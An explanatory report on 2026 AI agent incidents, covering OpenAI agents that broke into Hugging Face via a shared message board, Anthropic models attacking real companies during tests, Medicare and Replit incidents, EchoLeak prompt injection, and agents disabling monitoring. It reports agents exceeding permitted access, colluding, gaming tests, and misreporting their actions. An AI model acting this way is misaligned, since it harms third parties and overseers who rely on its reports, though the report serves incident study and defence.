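Painter and Gaudette both described AI agents that attack computers, but only Gaudette's case had a human attacker, so the defences differ. Hobbhahn's inspectors would work inside AI companies and do little to protect a water utility from a criminal using a freely available model. Changing a default password protects the utility from both the criminal and an agent acting on its own, though it won't show whether a model is deceiving its developer.

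Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them. Such underreporting makes it harder to rely on warning shots. The state laws that require a report of lost control only after an injury would miss most of these incidents.

Senators discussing China used a third vocabulary, that of a race. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan saw the United States as "between a rock and a hard place", since slower development could put it at a disadvantage. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa, who wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego doubted the premise, asking why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. His argument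 suggests that Beijing would not want to lose control of AI either, though it does not show that China would slow down.

### Outside Congress

Five days later, former employees of AI companies testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. The witnesses talked more about careless companies than about AI as a powerful captive. Coxon blamed a habit of moving fast and fixing things later, and said AI now wrote most of the companies' code while people no longer checked it very carefully. Kokotajlo, who testified under subpoena, called the field "more like psychology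 than engineering" and feared that companies would mistake "duct tape that will fall off later" for a solution. The predictions are personal judgements, but the council could check whether anyone reviews the code.

British and Australian agencies used plainer language in two statements that year. According to the House Democrats' letter, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two "unsanctioned actions" involving real outside accounts and services during its tests. "Unsanctioned" describes actions the agents had no authority to take, whether or not a barrier stood in their way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance from May also used terms such as privileges and configuration. Both agencies were technical bodies writing about agents in use or under test, so they had less need than a senator to hold the public's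 attention.

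## What happened in the 2026 incidents reported as escapes?

Most of the letters and hearings responded to disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July 2026 and Anthropic on 30 July. Both companies traced the break-ins to their models' attempts to pass a hacking test.

A British government test also went wrong that summer, and in September another OpenAI agent accessed the internet without permission. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. The main outside check is an investigation of part of the OpenAI case by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

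### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents fetched software packages through a relay, a third-party program called Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared the same Artifactory service and login, so an agent in one sandbox could leave a file where an agent in another would find it.

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May, when the agents were in training. On 12 May, an agent could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but the login it had given them allowed them to leave files, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, however, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

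Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The technical report gives the following sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. | Training and testing continued. |
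| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | Staff rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known routes. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. |
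| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity led staff to the agents, and then to the Hugging Face break-in. | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. |

The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage eight days later. Rebuilding Artifactory accidentally erased the board, and the agents soon made another.

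The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents mostly ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Both models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents in the tests neither used the board nor joined the attack. METR wrote that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but its president later told the Senate the number was roughly 10,000.

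On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that were already exposed on the public internet. Using these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

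OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in after an alert about attacks on its own research systems. The agents were behind those attacks too, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents with the break-in if they had not also attacked its own systems.

### Why did the agents do it?

The METR investigators largely agreed with OpenAI that the agents were trying to cheat, but thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the solutions. Many agents already had an answer they could have submitted, but wrongly predicted that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

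The test itself was part of the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, because a weakness in a program does not always give an attacker a way in. On an impossible task, an honest agent would have had to report that it could not finish, but OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

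Unsolvable tasks probably drove the agents to cheat, but OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. An agent with an unsolvable task keeps working long after others have finished, so it has more time to come across the board. The 93% figure is consistent with both explanations. Removing or repairing the unsolvable tasks would have helped in either case.

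OpenAI had also trained the main research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of its training rewarded the wrong kind of persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the model's training runs, as did serious cases of agents sharing information without permission.

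The message board then made each agent's behaviour worse. METR found that agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Agents already looking for a way to cheat were more likely to find the board, so this group was not typical.

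One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". The agents also interfered with each other, ignored requests to pause and argued about tactics. They had no single plan to get out, and many had lost track of their original tasks.

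Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, examining a period that OpenAI had chosen. To review about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could redact confidential information from the report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

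### The safeguards that were missing

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. It used this system on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitoring, and it knew what to look for.

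An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which OpenAI's staff had not done on 27 June.

The agents also lacked the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, which, among other things, tell a model to stay within its task. In later experiments, which the technical report calls preliminary, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the production set-up. If the results hold up, they suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test, as well as on the model's training.

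Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If 700 agents attack Hugging Face under one set-up, that reduction would still leave seven, and one agent's discovery can quickly spread to the others through a shared message board. OpenAI also could not have used every production safeguard in its tests, because some block dangerous hacking requests and would prevent the company from measuring how well a model can hack. An instruction to leave other people's computers alone would interfere much less with that measurement.

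OpenAI's fixes address most of these causes. It removed Artifactory from the sandboxes and is adding separate layers of network control, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent get online. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. New training rewards agents for stopping and reporting that a task is broken. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

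### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found six runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of these involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run that might have had internet access, whether or not the model came across a real system, so this rate is not the chance that a model will misbehave once it is online. To estimate that chance, you would need to know in how many runs the model came across a real system.

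The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Three models found signs that their targets were real, and each reacted differently.

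Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It obtained login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

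Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry where programmers share Python code. Early on, it noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network.

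To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account. Registering required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number before it found an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic thought a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

The third, an internal research model, could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. When it found that the application had no connection with the exercise, it concluded that this target was real and stopped. Anthropic welcomed this but said the model should have stopped sooner.

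Anthropic saw some reason for optimism because the research model was the newest of the three and Opus 4.7 the oldest. This is weak evidence that newer models behave better, as the company acknowledged. The models took different tests, and the research model's good example comes from a single run.

None of the victims had reported the incidents. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity themselves.

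### How different were the two cases?

Anthropic argued that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. Its clearest point was that the path was open to its models, so they had no restriction to get around. That is a real difference in what the models did.

The models' beliefs also differed. A false statement from Anthropic gave its models reason to think that everything they found was simulated. METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents often knew they were attacking a third party without permission. But Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real and carried on, so a false belief does not explain all of Anthropic's incidents.

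Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. It said it had found its incidents through a proactive review. That is true, but it began the review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins up to three months old. It also pointed out that its newest model had stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a problem with the model's own aims or conduct. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' conduct, attributing the incidents to motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as poor operational security. This brought its account closer to OpenAI's, which also attributed the incidents to both the environment and the models.

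The August post reports an experiment that helps explain how such conduct could arise. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training exercises that allowed cheating, then put it into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to others. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

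The main difference between the model and its earlier version was the extra training, so comparing them supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to do harm in other situations. The comparison does not show that this caused the actual incidents, and the model's targets were only text written by another AI model. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it credits its own quality checks for the better behaviour of its public models. But in those checks, during a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

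### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It briefly paused its internal hacking tests and has since added a program that blocks a model's action in real time if the model tries to get out of a test or unexpectedly gets online. The company also searched recent internal tests for escapes and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

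Outside testers who work with unreleased models that have reduced safeguards must now commit to a list of practices. The list includes the measures that Anthropic said in July could have helped, such as checking the internet connection beforehand and telling the model what is in scope. Testers should also make sure that each task is solvable, and stop a test if the model goes outside its limits.

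Anthropic also now wants testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a network mistake makes the second statement false, the model may conclude that the internet it has found is fake. The first is still a clear instruction after such a mistake.

Another item on the list is for testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the real test begins, under close supervision and without an internet connection. A model that gets out in this exercise has done what its testers asked, and it should then stop and report the weakness so they can fix it.

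### A British test with the internet switched on

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which agents had internet access from the start. The institute allowed this because it wanted to see what a capable attacker could do and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

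The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Two of these actions, which the House Democrats mentioned in their letter to OpenAI, came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

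One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done something similar with Artifactory, but these agents used a public website.

The institute wrote that this was "not a case of a model escaping" its sandbox. The agents had not tried to break into the institute's own systems, which the sandbox protected, but the internet connection left everyone else exposed. The institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

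The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July but went unnoticed because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The institute has since begun introducing live monitoring and finer control over which parts of the internet its agents can reach. Testers must also now justify each decision to grant internet access.

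In all three cases, some agents could not do what the testers had intended. A mistake in some of the British agents' instructions led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had solved, and two of Anthropic's three models turned to real companies after failing to reach their fictional targets. Checking that a test works as intended is therefore a safety measure as well as good science. But it would not have prevented all the misbehavior, since the British agents misbehaved in some runs even with the information they needed.

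### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet again. It was doing an information-search task without internet access when it found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent used this gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a weakness in its network restrictions.

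Asking a chatbot for help is much less serious than breaking into a company, but this was the first case of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had disclosed since announcing better security in August. The new controls had missed a route to the internet, though they had improved detection. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours.

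TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called the failed mechanism a "kill switch". The mechanism was much narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but its failure shows that a law would have to make companies test their shutdown mechanisms as well as install them.

OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and said it would resume training only after fixing the gap and attacking the system to look for other gaps. It expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Hours before the pause, the company had disclosed that it was also reviewing incidents from the summer involving American government websites.

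Those incidents were much less like escapes. OpenAI had asked agents to search the sites, but the agents went beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online. The danger came from what the agents did with internet access, and a stronger sandbox would not have changed their instructions or judgement.

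Meta also reported a problem during internal testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes it as "sandbox escape behavior", but uses the same phrase for Anthropic's incidents, in which the path was open. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether Meta's model broke through a barrier.

### The cases side by side

The table treats Anthropic's three models separately because they reached different conclusions about where they were.

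| Case | Was there a wall? | Forced, or an open path? | Task | What the agent believed | Who noticed, and how late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Yes, but many agents shared a service that could reach the internet | Forced, through unknown flaws | Solve hacking problems, some of them probably impossible | Often that Hugging Face was outside its task | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July; OpenAI made the connection a week later |
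| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No, though Anthropic thought there was | Open by mistake | Find a flag at a fictional company | First that the target was simulated, then that it was real; it continued | Anthropic, in a July review of incidents going back to April |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No, as above | Open by mistake | Find a flag in a fictional setting | That it was in a simulation, after considering that it might not be | The same review |
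| Anthropic, research model | No, as above | Open by mistake | Find a flag in a fictional setting | First that the target was simulated, then that it was real; it stopped | The same review |
| AISI, July | Yes, around the institute's own systems, but not between the agents and the internet | Open on purpose | Solve a hacking challenge | Unclear; the institute found mixed evidence | The institute's security team, about three days after the first actions |
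| OpenAI, September | Yes | Through a gap in the network controls | Search for information | — | Automatic monitoring, within 15 minutes; the run lasted another two and a half hours |

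## How do agents fail in everyday use?

People who use an agent for ordinary work rarely try to confine it. They give it a login, connect it to their email or database, and ask it to do something. If it causes damage, it usually does so with access that somebody meant it to have.

Agents repeatedly fail in four ways. An agent may use access that its task did not require, or do damage as a side effect of the task. Its owner may have connected it to more than they realised, or an outsider may have planted an instruction in something it reads. Many incidents combine two or more of these failures.

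### Access beyond the task

In permission misuse, an agent gets stuck, looks for another way to finish its task, and finds a password, key or account that works. A login page checks whether the password is correct but not what the agent intends to do, so little prevents the agent from continuing except its own judgement about whether it should.

In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) describes how that judgement failed in a test on 26 June 2026. A model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and paid from it to complete its task. The model's written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission. The reasoning then stated that the wallet's details were public, so anyone could steal the money, and ended with "We can deploy!" Later reasoning addressed whether this had been ethical and described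 the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

Least privilege would not have prevented this, because the testers had never granted the access. Requiring a person to approve every payment might have.

In other cases, the owner did grant the access. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study from Texas A&M University, mentions coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. An agent that publishes code needs an account that can publish, but these agents had no limit on what they could publish and no person to confirm it.

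Wang and colleagues also tested how readily agents use access they happen to find. They built offline copies of reported incidents and ran current AI models in them. In one, an agent collecting health statistics had a browser with a saved sign-in to a restricted part of a website. The models used the sign-in in 14 of 15 sessions. In 30 comparison sessions without the hazard, no model entered the restricted area.

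METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. METR believes most of the publicly reported cases happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overreached and deceived someone about it, and in five its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR found no case of an agent effectively disabling its monitoring or erasing its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

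### The Medicare breach

The health-statistics test was based on a real incident. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicine, and the model ended up running commands on an Australian government server.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's notice to the government, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small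 test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, also said that no personal information was believed to be affected, though investigations were continuing. He told reporters that the agent had met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (*Press conference*, 2026).

The agent got past the server's boundary here, not its own, because OpenAI had let it onto the internet to do research. The company has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. That would prevent a repeat in those settings, but a customer who wants an agent to research medical spending cannot block its internet access in the same way.

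According to OpenAI's notice, the agent in the June breach needed no account or password, whereas the models in the test by Wang and colleagues used a saved sign-in. The test result is good evidence that agents will use a sign-in they find, but it doesn't explain the breach.

The breach went unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of that address.

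In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the company Manifold Security. Sharma argued that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources could not see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor what their agents do.

### Damage in the course of the work

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. The user had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent also misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

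Reports blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident around that explanation, and in their version the loss happens in four steps:

1. A user reports that the search in a demonstration app is broken, and the agent works on a fix.
2. To check the fix, the agent runs the project's tests, as a careful programmer would.
3. The tests begin by recreating a table in the database, which wipes whatever was in it.
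4. The tests use the same database as the live site, so 1,206 real records disappear.

Current models wiped the records in about half of these sessions. When the researchers had the tests use a temporary database instead, the records survived all 15 times. Wang and colleagues could not see Replit's logs, so the experiment shows that a shared database can cause such a loss but doesn't prove that events happened in this order. Still, it makes the original failure look less like defiance, because an agent can run a test without treating it as a change, even if the project's documentation mentions the shared database.

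In 2026, OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can manage email, deleted more than 200 emails even though its user had told it only to suggest which ones to delete. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long jobs it condenses the earlier part of the conversation into a summary. The summary OpenClaw was working from left out the user's instruction.

Wang and colleagues describe other accidents with equally ordinary causes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online data community, by running a command that removes everything a project has set up in the cloud. Another agent transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. None of the five current models repeated the transfer in the main tests, though an older and much smaller model did.

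A specific warning can prevent many of these mistakes. The researchers added a note after each tool's output that named the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would wipe the live database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that left out the danger, harm still occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule the agent was about to break did not prevent most of the harm.

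Someone has to know about the danger to write the warning. A person who knows that the tests will wipe the live database can instead run them on a different database.

In another test, the models had to ask the user to confirm actions, and they caused no harm. But the user was simulated and approved only what the task required. Real people who see the same question many times a day may stop reading it.

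### Tools connected to more than their owners knew

The shared database in the Replit case was also a misconfiguration. Agents make these mistakes more dangerous because they explore the connections available to them, including ones the owner has forgotten.

In one typical failure, someone exposes a private file by mistake and an automated service copies it. The owner corrects the setting, but the copy remains, and an assistant that can search it keeps giving out the contents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 case in which Microsoft's Copilot drew on a cache, or store of copies, and returned the contents of private code repositories, including working passwords and keys, without anyone having to trick it or break into anything.

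The effect of a single setting is easier to see in an experiment. Wang and colleagues recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents coordinated through a service they happened to share. They put 70 agents in separate compartments and gave half of them an impossible task. Each of these 35 agents needed a decryption key that, according to a note it received, had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in the configuration listed a shared message board.

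The first request for a key appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started, and 11 of the 35 agents eventually posted a request. When the same line listed a service that agents could only read from, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the message board was still running. In the first experiment, no agent gave another a key, because none of the agents that held keys opened the board.

In a further run, the researchers told the agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the board anyway. The rule was therefore a poor substitute for removing the board. A higher share of agents posted than in the first experiment, but the rule may not have caused the increase, because this run also included a sentence about scoring that could have increased the pressure to finish.

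### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is the only one of the four failures that requires an attacker. The idea behind it predates language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Its operators had allowed it to write to the directory where it kept statistics about its use, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave it the name of the billing file, it overwrote the billing records.

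The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the operators and the user and couldn't keep track of whose authority it was using for what. Tighter restrictions on the user would not have helped. His solution was to attach the permission to each request, so that the compiler could write to a file the user chose only with that user's own authority.

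An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. A compiler at least has a separate slot for a file name, while an agent receives its owner's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as one stream of text. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated the danger with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
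2. The victim, who need not click on anything in it, later asks Copilot a question.
3. Copilot gathers material for its answer, including the attacker's email.
4. Copilot treats the instructions as part of its job and sends out data that the victim can see but the attacker cannot.

Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as a demonstration, since nobody documented harm to a customer.

The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the model and the route. When Wang and colleagues recreated attacks that relied on planted text, the five models caused harm in 0% to 28% of sessions. Attacks that used a malicious or altered tool succeeded much more often, in 49% to 73% of sessions. An agent has some reason to distrust an email from a stranger, but it normally trusts a tool that its owner has installed.

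One defence, similar to Hardy's solution, tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what the agent may do with it. The models caused no harm in the replications that used it. Filters that looked for suspicious wording did worse, because attackers could rephrase.

### The cases OpenAI has published

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing individual cases of agent misbehaviour under a new disclosure policy, starting with the six covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most had happened in May or June and gone unnoticed for months. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring.

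The table shows six of the published cases.

| When | Assigned work | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Research using a government website | Got around the site's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data |
| June | Looking up public data for a dashboard | Got into internal systems and changed them |
| 26 June | A test task that involved a payment | Paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |
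| 3 October | Repairing a testing system | Switched off alerts to the security team |
| 6 October | Grading another model's work | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found |
| Found on 6 October | Moving a program to a new set-up | Removed the program's monitor, then denied it |

OpenAI rated the first two as critical. In the hospital case, the agent considered several times whether its actions were ethical but continued. Another AI model graded its answers and marked some correct, so the agent may have earned a reward for using data it should not have had.

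The two monitoring cases began with a routine instruction. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack chat history. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent treated this as a reason to suppress the automatic alerts too. In the other case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to make a program match an existing example. The example had no monitor, so the agent removed the program's monitor and then told the user that it hadn't.

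Following instructions too literally could explain both removals, but it explains the denial much less well, and ABC News reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but it is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," the company said in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

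These cases weaken METR's reassurance that routine monitoring could catch such incidents, since both agents had interfered with the monitoring, using permissions they already had. A programmer who repairs a testing system or moves a program can usually change its alerts, and so could an agent doing the same job. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable.

Many of OpenAI's cases come from training and testing, often with unreleased models, so they are an imperfect guide to what customers see. The two monitoring cases are closer to everyday use because they happened during ordinary programming work inside the company.

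### How common is each kind?

Nobody has a reliable rate for any of these failures, because no public source gives the number of tasks agents carry out or the number that go wrong. The available studies can only describe incidents that people have found and reported.

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept 199 that they could verify and in which an agent's own action caused the harm. The largest category was planted instructions, with 82 incidents, but this mostly reflects what security researchers choose to study. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but only two of the 72 incidents that had harmed someone in actual use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker.

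In those 72 incidents, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23), and having authority that nobody checked (21). In another ten the agent went beyond its assigned goal, and in seven it broke an explicit instruction. The most common harm was lost data (32). Ten of the 72 incidents, about one in seven, were breaches of containment, though this leaves out most incidents from companies' own tests, which the researchers counted separately.

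Wang and colleagues write that in the 62 incidents without an attacker, the agents did what their task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. This description is too favorable to some of the agents, because many of the 72 overstepped their goal or ignored an instruction.

The totals also make the categories look more certain than they are. Two AI models labelled the incidents, and a third settled disagreements. When a model relabelled all 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, its answers matched them in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause.

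Kumar and colleagues used different rules and got different results. Their registry contains 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026, including 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. But almost half of the 92 involved autonomous physical machines that do not use generative AI. Of the 81 cases of real harm in which a generative AI agent acted, 34 (42%) had no attacker. The corresponding share in the other study was 86%.

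Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's operator was malicious and put ten campaigns against agents in a separate group. Kumar and colleagues' registry includes misuse, so it can count a criminal using an agent to break into a company as an attack, while Wang and colleagues leave that case out.

| Collection | Size | Share relevant here | Main distortion |
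|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents, 72 with harm in actual use | 62 of the 72 had no attacker | Excludes malicious operators |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, 81 with real harm by a generative AI agent | 34 of the 81 had no attacker | Depends heavily on a few prolific publishers |
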